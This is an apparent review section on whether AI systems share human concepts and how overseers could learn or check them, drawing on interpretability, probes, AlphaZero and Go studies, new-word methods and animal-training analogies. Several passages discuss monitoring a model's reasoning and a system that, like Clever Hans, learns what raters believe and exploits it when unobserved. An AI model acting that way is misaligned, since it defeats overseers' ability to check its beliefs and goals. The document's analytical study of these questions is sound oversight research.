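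People looked at the photographs that scored highest on each dimension and said what, if anything, they had in common. They found no pattern in 78% of the least shared dimensions, compared with 4% of the most shared. About 80% of the most shared dimensions reflected a kind of object or another meaningful category, sometimes together with a similar appearance. Models with more of the shared dimensions were also better at predicting which objects people judge to be similar. Untrained networks scored near zero for shared dimensions, so the agreement here comes from training.

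This is some of the best evidence that the dimensions models share with each other are also ones they share with people. But model size did not explain which dimensions were shared, and neither did performance, architecture or training data. The dimensions specific to one model also contributed about as much to its pattern of similarities as the shared ones, so people cannot interpret a substantial part of what a model represents. And the models all learned from pictures that people chose to take, so the agreement is less surprising than it would be if they had learned about the world independently.

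Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) directly compared language models with people in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*. More than 12,000 people had seen objects in threes and picked the odd one out. The researchers asked each of 77 models, with 100 million to 42 billion parameters, 35,000 similar questions, such as whether a lion is more like a banjo or a car. They used the answers to build a map of 128 objects for each model, rotated and stretched it to fit the human map as well as possible, and measured how much of the human arrangement it explained.

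The number of parameters had little influence. Instruction tuning, or training on requests paired with good answers, was one of the strongest predictors. The same overall pattern held for 213 emotion words, which are closer to the concepts people want to convey through feedback.

This suggests that demonstration, a kind of feedback, brings a model's concepts closer to ours. However, the test consists of questions, and a model without instruction tuning may answer them badly even if its concepts are fine. Tuning could have changed how the models represent things like lions and banjos, or only made those representations easier to infer from their answers.

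Comparing language models with the brain doesn't require answers. Researchers usually give the same text to a person in a scanner and to a language model. They fit a linear formula that predicts the person's brain activity from the model's internal activity, then check how well the predictions correlate with the recordings. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 such studies, several of which found that larger models predict brain activity better.

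A larger model also represents each word with more numbers, which gives the formula more inputs. One of the studies, by Lin and others, therefore compared trained models with untrained ones of the same dimensions. The benefit of size then shrank or reversed, and training may have contributed less in the larger models. Another study found that models trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child to encounter, predicted brain activity almost as well as models trained on billions. The evidence on instruction tuning conflicts. One study found an average improvement of 6%, and another found no significant benefit among models of equal size.

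López-Cardona and colleagues still conclude that the evidence favours convergence between models and brains. That seems fair if it means that the two have something in common. It is much less clear that models become more similar to brains as they grow, since the study that best controlled for dimensions found no such trend.

A model could also become less similar to people without losing any of their concepts, since finer concepts can be combined into coarser ones. A botanist who distinguishes forty kinds of oak will sort leaves differently from a child, which would lower the similarity score between them. A low similarity to people is therefore weak evidence that a model has lost a human concept. High similarity between two models is also weak evidence that either has the concept.

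### A valley of confused abstractions

The 2019 essay *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes a conjecture about how easy models are to understand. Olah is known for his research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Another researcher wrote the essay after long exchanges with Olah, and stresses that it gives the writer's own interpretation of Olah's beliefs.

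Very simple models, such as a linear regression, are easy to understand because they have only a few coefficients, each with a clear meaning. Somewhat stronger models are harder to understand. According to the conjecture, they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they use confused ones that only roughly match. As models get stronger still, their concepts should become clearer until the models reach about human level. Beyond that, the concepts should stay crisp but become "quite alien". People now call the dip in interpretability between simple and human-level models the valley of confused abstractions.

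Olah's evidence came from image classifiers. For example, InceptionV1 seemed easier to interpret than the older, weaker AlexNet. The essay's author adds that the decline beyond human level may only reflect the limits of an unaided human overseer, and that an overseer with AI assistance might keep up.

In the forum discussion *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda doubted that language models follow this curve. Tiny image models are very hard to interpret, but he and others had found tiny language models fairly easy to interpret, and easier than large ones. The other participant had assumed that this fitted the conjecture, with the tiny models on the near side of the valley and the large ones not yet across it. Both readings fit because the curve isn't tied to particular model sizes, so anyone who finds a model hard to understand can place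 it in the valley.

In a reply in the discussion, a commenter who is evidently Olah writes that he drew the curve for a talk in about 2017 and that people shouldn't take it too seriously. He still sees a trend in vision models. A model with no hidden layer that recognises handwritten digits is easy to understand, one with a single hidden layer is very hard, and larger models for more varied images are easier than the single-hidden-layer model. But he calls these observations unsystematic and offers several explanations for the trend besides confused concepts.

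One of them is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons, so that a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. He thinks this is the main difficulty in language models. If so, a model could look baffling even though its concepts are ordinary ones packed tightly together. A tool that separates the features, such as a sparse autoencoder, would then reveal concepts that people recognise. It would not help in the same way if the features were alien.

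*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) tests the rising part of the curve more systematically. The paper comes from Guide Labs, which builds language models that must pass information through a layer of labelled concepts before choosing a word. To get the labels, the team extracted more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents and trained another model to mark where each concept occurs in the training text. The layer also has room for unlabelled concepts, because no list covers everything a text contains.

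The researchers trained such models with amounts of computation that varied by a factor of about 1,000. Models trained with more computation predicted the labelled concepts more accurately and separated them more cleanly from the unlabelled ones. They also routed more of each prediction through concepts instead of a leftover channel, and their internal patterns for the concepts matched human labels more closely. The extra layer made the models slightly worse at predicting text, but this effect did not grow with model size.

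So a world model can become richer without becoming less readable, at least in this range. The result is less informative about ordinary models, because training rewarded these models for matching the labels, which more computation should help them do. The largest, with 8 billion parameters, is also far from the point at which Olah expected alien concepts. The 33,000 labels came from human documents, so any concept that no human has written about would have to go into the unlabelled part.

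OpenAI reported a less encouraging result for a much stronger system, saying in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor. This is weak evidence that the model's concepts are alien, unless its reasoning is hard to follow even when set out in full. A system can become harder to monitor while its concepts stay familiar, just as an accountant who stops showing her working becomes harder to check although she still thinks in terms of income and debts. The practical loss for an overseer may be the same in either case, because she sees less of what leads to an answer.

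The last part of the curve is therefore largely untested. Chess is one exception, since chess programs passed human level long ago and strong players have learned some of their concepts. In most other fields, researchers can recognise a crisp human concept inside a model much more easily than a crisp alien one, which might look like noise.

### What a probe reads

Even if a model has the human concept of truth, overseers still need to find out what the model takes to be true in a particular case. A probe is the most direct attempt. In its simplest form, it computes

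p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the model's representation of a statement, w and b are numbers learned from examples, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. If the researchers train the probe on statements labelled true or false, p is its estimate that a new statement is true.

Such probes have often recovered correct answers that were missing from a model's output, but the researchers in those studies had true answers for training or checking the probes.

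In 2022 Collin Burns, later the first author of the weak-to-strong study, and others proposed a way to train a probe without labels. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. If the probe gives probability p₊ to "the diamond is in the vault" and p₋ to "the diamond is not in the vault", training minimises

(p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + (min(p₊, p₋))²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalises splitting the probability evenly. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a total penalty of 0.01, whereas 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

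This rules out many things that a probe might pick up, such as whether a statement mentions diamonds. However, 0.1 and 0.9 also give 0.01, so the formula doesn't distinguish a probe for truth from a probe for falsehood. More seriously, it doesn't distinguish truth from anyone's confident opinion. An overseer who is sure that the diamond is in the vault also rejects the statement that it is not there, so a probe for her beliefs could score as well as one for the facts. Training a probe without labels therefore doesn't remove the ambiguity that labels had.

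A probe can also read information that the model does not use, because it shows only that the information is "decodable", as Madsen and colleagues put it. A steel bridge expands in the heat, so an engineer could work out the temperature from its length, but the bridge does nothing with that information. Similarly, *Convergence Without Understanding* found that information shared by the language models it studied did not drive their answers.

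One experiment by Chen and colleagues shows how a probe can mislead in both directions. Their small hybrid models read a list of addresses, each with a value, followed by a series of swaps that changed which address counted as the current one. The models then had to give the value at the address that was current at the end. A probe could read this value from the attention part every time, but from the recurrent part only 0.4% of the time. Disabling either part cut accuracy to 3% or less, so the models needed the recurrent part, even though the probe results alone might have suggested that it didn't matter.

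To answer correctly, the models also had to keep track of the current address. A probe on the last recurrent layer could read it in only one of the three models that had learned the task. The others must have held this information elsewhere or in a form the probe couldn't detect. A probe's failure to find information is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it.

Disabling part of a network is a crude test because it puts the network in a state that never occurred in training. A better test is to change only the pattern that the probe detects, much as researchers have steered models by adding or subtracting a feature. If the pattern represents the model's belief that the diamond is in the vault, reversing it should make the model act as though the diamond were gone.

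Reversing the pattern might make the system answer "the diamond is gone", but reversing a pattern that stood for the overseer's opinion could have the same effect if the system gives the answers she expects. Actions whose success depends on the diamond itself can distinguish the two cases. A system that has the goal of moving the diamond and represents it as stolen should stop sending a robot to the vault, whatever the overseer thinks. If reversing the pattern changes the system's answers to people but not where it sends the robot, the probe has probably found a prediction about people.

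Besides a probe, the researchers need a system that acts on the fact in question, and they have to know which actions would make sense if the fact were different. They can meet both conditions when the fact is whether a diamond is in a vault. For a fact about a new protein or a proof that nobody can follow, they may not know how believing it would change the system's actions. They would then have to rely on a probe that had passed the test on simpler facts, and assume that the system represents the harder ones in the same way.

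## Studies in which people learn a machine's concepts

Overseers could judge more of what a system does if they learned some of its concepts. Chess is convenient for trying this because programs have long played better than people and the winner of a game is clear. Kim (2023) points out in a talk, *Alignment and Interpretability*, that ratings also identify the best human players, and that researchers can test those players on new positions to see whether they have learned anything.

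### From AlphaZero to four grandmasters

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) nevertheless found many human chess concepts in the program's internal activity. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts that people lack.

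AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. In each position, the search ends up preferring one line of play and rejecting others. Schut and colleagues assumed that there is often a reason for the preference, and that the reason corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity. Write z⁺ₜ for the network's representation of the position t moves into the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ for the same point in a rejected line. The researchers looked for a list of numbers v such that

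v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t

The product v · z scores how strongly the concept is present in a position. Many lists satisfy these conditions, so the researchers chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which makes most entries zero. For a plan that avoids something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality. A reward model learns from human comparisons in much the same way, but here AlphaZero's search provides the comparisons instead of a human rater.

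To find sophisticated concepts, the researchers used only positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. They then filtered the candidate concepts twice, first by whether they could teach each one to an earlier version of AlphaZero. They chose an earlier version that picked the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the positions that exemplified the concept, trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. They kept the concept only if the earlier version improved more than it did after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

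The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network. For each set, they found the basic patterns needed to rebuild all the network's representations of those positions. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games required 8,269 patterns and the human games 7,857. A concept passed if, for any given number of patterns, AlphaZero's reproduced it more accurately than the human ones. This removed another 27.1%, so only about 17 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters. Because the filter compares games rather than what players know, a grandmaster may already know a concept that passes if it rarely appears in human play.

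The grandmasters were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, according to the preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). Each received a different set of three or four concepts and began by solving four puzzles for each concept. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts to them or labelled the puzzles. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Schut and colleagues published the scores without names:

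| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, their score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues give the average gain as 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because their counts imply at least 0.3 if each concept is treated as one observation. The gain is therefore less certain than they suggest, though chance still isn't the most likely explanation.

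In one puzzle, the grandmaster made a natural developing move, bishop to e3. AlphaZero first played the bishop to g5, which provokes Black into pushing a pawn to h6, then retreated it to e3. The pawn move weakens the defences around Black's king, so White can later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position, whereas the same sacrifice loses without the pawn on h6. After seeing AlphaZero's analysis, the grandmaster called the idea clever and went from solving 0 of 4 puzzles on this concept to solving 2 of 4. But Schut and colleagues could describe only roughly what the concept's puzzles had in common.

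The study had no control group of grandmasters who solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's continuations, or who studied continuations for unrelated concepts. A player who noticed that the answers tended to break ordinary chess principles could have improved on every concept without learning any of them. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility but argue that players at this level already look for non-obvious moves. They also assigned puzzles to the first and last sets at random, so the last set could have been easier only by chance, but chance matters with only four puzzles per concept. Their experiment with the earlier version of AlphaZero included a comparison with random positions, and a larger study could do the same with people.

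Much like a system that learns from feedback, the grandmasters saw a few examples with approved answers and had to work out the concept behind them. Many of the examples would also have fitted a different concept, "look for moves that break the rules".

Schut and colleagues call their result a proof of concept. The result is good evidence that very strong players can learn something from AlphaZero's analysis in a short time, but weaker evidence that they learned the network's particular concepts. The filters also kept only concepts that another network could learn quickly, so the scores don't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn.

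### Professional Go players after AlphaGo

Records of professional Go games provide evidence from far more people, though they don't come from a teaching experiment. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves from games played between 1950 and 2021. It used a superhuman program to compare the chance of winning after each human move with the chance after the move the program would have chosen. Players' decisions became significantly better after superhuman programs appeared.

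*Computers and chess masters*, a review, reports that the quality of players' decisions was fairly stable until early 2017, when a free program based on deep learning came out. Decision quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off about two points higher in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones. The review also describes a natural experiment in which players in the Korean army, who had no access to such a program, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. The programs therefore probably caused the improvement, but players could have used them either to understand the game better or to memorise good moves.

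*Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* discusses a steep rise since 2017 in how often human Go players make the move that a program like AlphaGo Zero would choose. It suggests that people may be copying the programs' solutions and passing them on.

The 2023 study of professional players therefore looked at novel decisions, meaning moves that had not appeared in earlier games. These became more frequent after superhuman programs arrived, and also became associated with better decisions, so players weren't just repeating what other people had played. But a move memorised from a program also counts as novel the first time a professional plays it, so the count alone can't distinguish memorising a move from understanding the program's idea and applying it somewhere new. Better play late in the game, in positions that nobody could have prepared, would be stronger evidence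 of understanding.

Human Go players are still much weaker than AlphaGo Zero, however they learned. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that no human player has had an Elo rating above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero's is 5,185. By the Elo formula, a player rated 3,900 would win fewer than one game in 1,600 against AlphaGo Zero.

### New words for a model's concepts

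Schut and colleagues taught AlphaZero's concepts with examples, so they didn't need names for them. In other fields, people would want to discuss what a system has learned and may not have the words.

Kim compares this to explaining the Korean word "jeong", an affection between liking and love that is never romantic and grows only with time. The word has no English equivalent, so a foreigner would have to learn a good deal about Korean culture to understand it properly. Kim expects the gap between people and machines to be larger, since they don't share even basic things like having families or wanting to survive.

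Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose coining new words for machine concepts. If researchers label a pattern in a network "sentiment", they will tend to assume that it matches what people mean by sentiment. A new word reminds them that it may not. Hewitt and colleagues argue that longer descriptions are not an adequate substitute, because someone without the word "house" could describe a house every time but couldn't easily go on to form "houseboat". They assume that human and machine concepts differ, and they expect the gap to widen as systems surpass people. Studies comparing representations have not settled whether the gap does widen.

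In their method, the developer adds one word to a model's vocabulary. The model represents each word as a list of numbers, and training adjusts only the new word's list until requests that contain the word lead to the desired kind of answer. The rest of the model doesn't change, so the model behaves exactly as before on requests without the word.

A new word can convey a human concept to a model. When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma, a model from Google, to guess a hidden number from 1 to 9, it nearly always said 5 or 7. Even after 100 guesses, it had only about a 20% chance of having found the number, whereas random guessing has a 69% chance after ten. A new word trained to stand for diversity made Gemma's guesses much more varied.

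To learn from the model, the researchers had Gemma score several of its own answers to each request. They then trained a word on the contrast between the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, so that the word would stand for the model's own concept of "good". A request for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely good in this sense produced an effusive recipe, while a request for one that was extremely *not* good produced a refusal on safety grounds. On average, answers to the first kind of request scored 3.8 out of 5, and answers to the second scored 3.2. This shows that Gemma gives refusals low scores, which is useful to know but easy to express in ordinary English.

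In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) prompted Gemma to explain the new words it had been taught. Its explanation of a word for deliberately wrong answers was "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers", though no training example had contained a description. To test such explanations, the researchers substituted them for the new word and checked whether the model behaved the same way. Across seven simple concepts, the new words produced on average 92% of the intended change in behaviour, compared with 83% for summaries of the model's explanations and 39% for its best single-word synonyms.

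Gemma gave one baffling synonym, "lack", for a word that led to one-sentence answers. When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. With the same request, the median length for a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms.

An explanation can therefore work on a model without making sense to a person. Some synonyms may also reflect how training began rather than what the model learned. One word, for answers that use "like" very often, started out with the same numbers as "single", and the model's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". A better test of people's understanding, similar to the grandmasters' puzzles, would have them read the model's explanation and then predict how it would answer new requests.

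Nearly all the concepts in these experiments were ones that people had chosen and could name, such as flattery. The main exception was a word for answers to which Gemini, a stronger model, would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer. With this word, Gemma gave such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the researchers showed it five examples instead. People have no everyday concept of this property. The new word let them ask for such answers, and a calculation confirmed that they had got them, but they still didn't know what the answers had in common.

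### Checking a proof without understanding it

Mathematicians can now do something similar with the Lean-checked proofs in OpenAI's October 2026 release. They can rely on a result without following its proof, as long as the formal statement means what they think it means and they trust the checker.

The conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes fits on one line, even if a proof of it would run to 10,000 pages and use ideas no human has ever had. Lean would check every step of any such proof by the same fixed rules. The reader would still need to check the definitions, because if somebody had defined "prime" in a way that accidentally included 9, Lean could certify a different theorem that looked like the famous conjecture.

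Mathematicians also want things that Lean doesn't check. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) notes that a certificate doesn't establish that a result is new or important. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, some mathematicians doubt that the solutions are clear enough for others to build on. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI published shortened summaries of the model's reasoning for only 10 of the 372 groups of results, and that the company says it will fund workshops on understanding major results. The certificates should help specialists understand the results, because they can spend months on a checked proof knowing that they won't find a false step. The grandmasters had a similar reason to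 take AlphaZero's odd moves seriously.

Checking a system's goals in the same way would be useful. Suppose a hospital asks a system for a treatment plan and a proof that the plan is good for the patients. Checking the proof would require a formal definition of "good for the patients". The hospital could write down parts of that definition, such as a maximum dose for each drug, and a proof that the plan respects these limits would be worth having. But there is no agreed formula for weighing a longer life against more pain, or a patient's wishes against the family's fears. A plan could meet every written requirement and still do harm that those requirements don't cover.

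Mathematicians who formalise a problem can compare the result with the original problem, which they all understand in the same way, but people who tried to formalise a value would often disagree about what that value is. Kim separates the technical question of how to encode values from the question of what the values are. People have to answer both questions before they can use a proof checker.

Even an agreed formula would apply to a model of the hospital rather than to the hospital. A proof that no patient will receive an overdose might depend on the pumps delivering the amounts they display. The programmers of Yudkowsky's diamond maximiser had the same difficulty connecting their definition to actual carbon.

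Proof checking is valuable because it lets mathematicians accept a proof from an author they don't trust. For the same reason, a correct proof gives them no information about what its author is trying to achieve. People who plan to leave a system unsupervised need to know what it will do in situations nobody has specified, and they can't learn that from the theorems it has proved.

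## Studies of communication between humans and other animals

People who train animals can't explain what they want or ask an animal what it is trying to achieve. They reward some of what it does and watch what it does next, much as developers do when they train an AI system with feedback. The trainer usually knows far more than the animal, so most animal studies show what feedback can convey under favourable conditions. People overseeing an AI system that knows more than they do are closer to the position of an animal getting people to do something for it.

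### Pigeons and photographs

In 1964 Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland published an experiment on whether pigeons could learn to detect people in photographs. Herrnstein describes the procedure in *Biology Can Use Trained Animals*. In each session a hungry pigeon saw about 80 slides, half of which showed a person or part of one. Pecking a key sometimes produced food if the slide showed a person, but otherwise it produced none and could keep the slide on the screen longer. The slides came from all over the world and showed people from any angle, near or far, in bright or dim light.

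Within a few weeks, the pigeons pecked quickly at slides with people and slowly or not at all at the others. They sorted new slides about as accurately as the researchers could. A simple reward was enough to teach them the category, even though the researchers couldn't have written down the rule, because they knew of no list of visual features that would pick out every picture of a person.

The birds' mistakes suggest that their category was close but not identical to the human one. They missed people who were far away or partly hidden, as a human might. But they sometimes pecked at pictures of cars and bicycles, which often appear with people. Herrnstein claims only that the pigeons had learned the category "person" or one similar enough to sort these pictures correctly.

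In *Natural Concepts in Pigeons*, Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable (1976) repeated the experiment with trees, water and one particular woman, photographed from time to time over about a year. They tested the birds on 800 new pictures for each category. The chance that a pigeon pecked faster at a picture with a tree than at one without averaged 0.85, where 0.5 would mean it couldn't tell them apart. The average was 0.79 for both water and the woman. The pictures without trees included a stick of celery and a vine on a wall, so the birds weren't just pecking at anything green.

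However, to avoid ambiguous cases, the researchers had left out every picture with a shrub or a bush. The experiment therefore shows that pigeons and people agree about clear cases of trees, but not how pigeons would classify ambiguous ones. For a concept such as harm, people most need to know how an AI system will handle the ambiguous cases.

### Reading slides for cancer

Levenson, Krupinski and colleagues (2015), in *Pigeons (Columba livia) as Trainable Observers of Pathology and Radiology Breast Cancer*, trained pigeons to distinguish benign from malignant breast tissue, which people also need training to do. A pigeon looked at an image of tissue on a touchscreen and then pecked a blue or a yellow button, one for benign and the other for malignant. A correct choice earned a food pellet. After a mistake, the same image came back until the bird got it right. The pigeons' accuracy rose from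 50% to 85% in 15 days.

The pigeons could have done this by memorising the images, since each bird had trained on only 24 at the first magnification. The researchers therefore mixed in 24 new ones. They gave food after every answer to a new image, right or wrong, so that the test wouldn't teach the birds which answers were right. The pigeons were right on 87% of the familiar images and 85% of the new ones.

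The malignant samples also tended to be darker, with more contrast. To find out how much this mattered, the researchers trained four other pigeons on images that all had the same purple hue and roughly the same brightness. These birds also learned the task and did better than chance on new images, but significantly worse than the first group. So shape and texture were enough to sort many of the images, but the first group had probably relied partly on colour or brightness.

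The method failed with X-ray images of breast masses, which even radiologists find hard to classify. After 80 days of training, two of the four birds chose correctly about 80% of the time and the other two about 60%. On new images, the four birds together scored 50% on the first day and 44% over the next four, so they had only memorised the training images. A trainer who looked only at the training scores would have thought the two best birds could recognise a malignant mass.

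AI systems also need to be tested on new cases. But Levenson and colleagues knew the right answers from pathology, and a computer ran the sessions and dispensed the food, so the birds could not pick up the answer from a person in the chamber or learn to predict a rater's opinions.

### A horse that watched its questioner

In the early 1900s Wilhelm von Osten, a retired schoolteacher in Berlin, believed he had taught his horse, Clever Hans, arithmetic. Hans could see people as he tapped out his answers with a hoof, and he got food when he was right. A group of experts examined him and found no trickery, and he could answer questions from strangers, not just from his owner.

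The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied what the questioner knew and what the horse could see. Hans usually answered correctly if the questioner knew the answer and was in view. He failed if the questioner didn't know it or if blinkers hid the questioner. Pfungst discovered that people leaned forward slightly after asking a question and straightened a little when the taps reached the right number. Hans had learned to stop tapping when he saw the questioner straighten.

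Von Osten rewarded Hans for correct answers, so the feedback was accurate. But Hans earned the same food whether he worked out the sum or tapped until the questioner straightened up, and he was capable only of the second. More sums of the same kind, however carefully marked, would not have taught him to add. Hans was in effect a crude human simulator, since his answers depended on what the questioner believed. If a questioner had been convinced that 7 and 5 make 13, Hans would probably have tapped 13 times.

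Hans the horse noticed movements that his overseers didn't know they were making. An AI system could find similar clues in feedback, such as a rater's habits or the wording of a test, and its developers might not realise they were there. Hans had to see a person to pick up his clues, but a language model can learn in training what raters tend to believe and still use that knowledge when no rater is present.

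Pfungst found this out from the horse's behavior alone, using questions with answers that he could check but the questioner didn't know. Developers can design similar tests for an AI system, but only where somebody knows the answers.

### Dogs that learn words

A few dogs learn words from their owners much as children do, through play and conversation. *Vocabulary Learning in a Yorkshire Terrier* describes the border collie Rico, who could fetch more than 200 items by name. When Rico heard an unfamiliar name, he could pick out the one new item among toys whose names he knew. Another border collie, Chaser, later learned the names of more than 1,000 objects. Her trainers tested her while they could not see the toys, to rule out clues like those Hans had used.

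A dog that learns a toy's name may have learned only a label for that one object. In 2025 Claudia Fugazza and colleagues tested whether dogs could learn a category based on how people use toys rather than how the toys look. Science News' *Tug or fetch?* reports that owners used some toys for fetch and others for tug-of-war, saying "throw" or "pull" as they played. The researchers had assigned the toys at random, so a toy's shape gave no clue to its category. Once the dogs had learned the words, the owners played the same games with new toys without saying either word. The owners then asked the dogs to bring "a pull" or "a throw" from a pile of old and new toys.

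On average, the dogs picked a suitable new toy in 31 of 48 trials. When they made a mistake, they usually chose an old toy, whose label they had heard. Some of these choices may not have been misunderstandings, because an old tug toy is also a reasonable response to "bring me a pull".

The dogs had therefore extended a word to objects that nobody had used it for, based on a property they couldn't see in the pile. This is strong evidence that they had learned more than a list of names. But fetch and tug-of-war are among the things that matter most to a dog, so the owners' words marked a distinction that was obvious to the dogs. The experiment is weaker evidence that a dog could learn a category that matters only to people, such as "expensive".

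The dogs in Fugazza's study were also unusual. The team recruited 11 that were already known for learning words, and seven finished. According to *Toy exploration in gifted word learner dogs and typical dogs*, most dogs don't learn the names of objects, although they too hear people talk every day. *Investigating responses to object-labels in the domestic dog (Canis familiaris)* tested ordinary dogs whose owners said they knew the names of at least two objects. The dogs did better than chance as a group, but only one did so individually.

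Owners may overestimate what their dogs understand because they say "ball" while looking at the ball, or when the dog would have fetched it anyway. Results also depend heavily on the learner. A few dogs learned hundreds of words, while most dogs with a similar upbringing learned hardly any. Similarly, the same training data can affect different AI models very differently.

### The dispute over ape language

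Researchers have disagreed for decades about whether apes can learn something like a language. In 1973 Herbert Terrace of Columbia University began a project to teach sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned about 125 signs and often used several in a row. At first Terrace thought some of these sequences followed rules of grammar. But in 1979 he and his colleagues concluded in *Can an Ape Create a Sentence?* that they probably didn't. Nim's longer sequences mostly repeated the same signs, and in the longest, which had 16 signs, he asked for an orange again and again. Video recordings showed that he often copied signs his teacher had just made.

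Others blamed Nim's training. He had dozens of teachers, and many of his lessons were drills in a small, bare room. Allen and Beatrix Gardner had raised Washoe, the chimpanzee they taught to sign, in a more natural and sociable setting. A later study found that Nim signed more spontaneously in relaxed conversation than in drills.

Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and her colleagues studied Kanzi, a bonobo who began learning symbols while researchers were teaching his adoptive mother. In the late 1980s they gave him hundreds of unfamiliar spoken requests, and he carried out about 72% correctly, compared with 66% for a two-year-old girl. Sceptics replied that an ape can often guess what to do from the main words and the objects in front of him, without understanding the grammar.

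So it remains hard to say whether Nim lacked the ability or feedback failed to draw it out. The same question arises when an AI system fails to learn something. A language model already has a good command of grammar before feedback training, so Nim's limits are weak evidence about what it can learn. His teachers' mistake is more relevant to AI. They hoped to see sentences and could mistake a string of signs for one, even when they had prompted some of the signs themselves. A rater who reads a fluent answer about kindness could similarly overestimate the model's grasp of the concept.

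### Birds that lead people to honey

In all these cases, the more capable party gave the feedback. The greater honeyguide, an African bird that eats beeswax, is less capable than people but gets them to work for it. The University of Cambridge's *How honeyguide birds talk to people* (2016) describes how the bird attracts a person's attention with a special call, then flies from tree to tree towards a wild bees' nest. The person smokes out the bees, opens the nest and takes the honey, and the bird eats the wax that remains.

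People can also call the bird. Yao honey hunters in Mozambique use a loud trill followed by a grunt, which they learn from earlier generations. Claire Spottiswoode and two colleagues tested this call in *Reciprocal signaling in honeyguide-human mutualism*. They played recordings of it on some honey-hunting trips and, on the rest, either words called out by honey hunters or the calls of another bird. The honey-hunting call raised the chance that a honeyguide would lead the group from about 33% to 66%, and the chance of finding a nest with the bird's help from 17% to 54%. These figures imply that about half of the guided trips led to a nest with the other sounds and about four-fifths with the call, so the call may do more than prompt birds to start leading.

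Honey hunters' signals to honeyguides differ from place to place. *Culturally-determined interspecies communication between humans and honeyguides* compared the call of Yao honey hunters in Mozambique with the whistles of Hadza honey hunters in Tanzania. BirdGuides reports that honeyguides in Tanzania were over three times more likely to cooperate when they heard the local signal than the foreign one, and those in Mozambique were almost twice as likely. According to a later University of Cambridge account, Spottiswoode thinks the guiding behaviour evolved long ago and that the birds learn the local calls.

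Two species as different as humans and honeyguides can communicate reliably without sharing much of a world model, but each side conveys very little. The person's call means roughly "I'm looking for honey", and the bird's behaviour means "there is a bees' nest this way". A honeyguide cannot ask people to spare a particular tree or leave more wax.

People can misread what a honeyguide is trying to do even in this narrow exchange, after centuries of successful cooperation. Yao honey hunters reward honeyguides with wax after a harvest, and they believe a bird that gets none will lead them to fewer nests or to dangerous animals. *To Bees or Not to Bees* found that honeyguides do sometimes lead people to other animals, but probably not as punishment.

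The partnership works because people want the honey and the bird wants the wax. The bird doesn't have to change what people want, and it couldn't. If a village started buying sugar instead, the bird's calls would give nobody a new reason to collect honey. Humans could have a similar relationship with a far more capable AI system if it happened to want something that only people could provide. But a system that capable might find another way to get it, and feedback is supposed to give the system the right goals rather than rely on goals it already has.

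### The cry in the purr

In *The cry embedded within the purr*, McComb, Taylor and colleagues studied how cats ask for food by purring. They recorded cats purring for food and purring in other situations, then played the recordings to people at equal volume. Even people who had never owned a cat judged the food-seeking purrs more urgent and less pleasant.

These purrs contain a higher sound, similar to a cry or meow. When the researchers removed only this sound from the recordings, listeners found the purrs significantly less urgent. National Geographic's *Cats manipulate their owners with a cry embedded in a purr* adds that the study used recordings of 10 cats and 50 listeners, and that the sound's pitch, around 380 hertz, is close to a crying baby's. McComb and colleagues suggest that cats exploit a sensitivity to such sounds that helps mammals care for their young.

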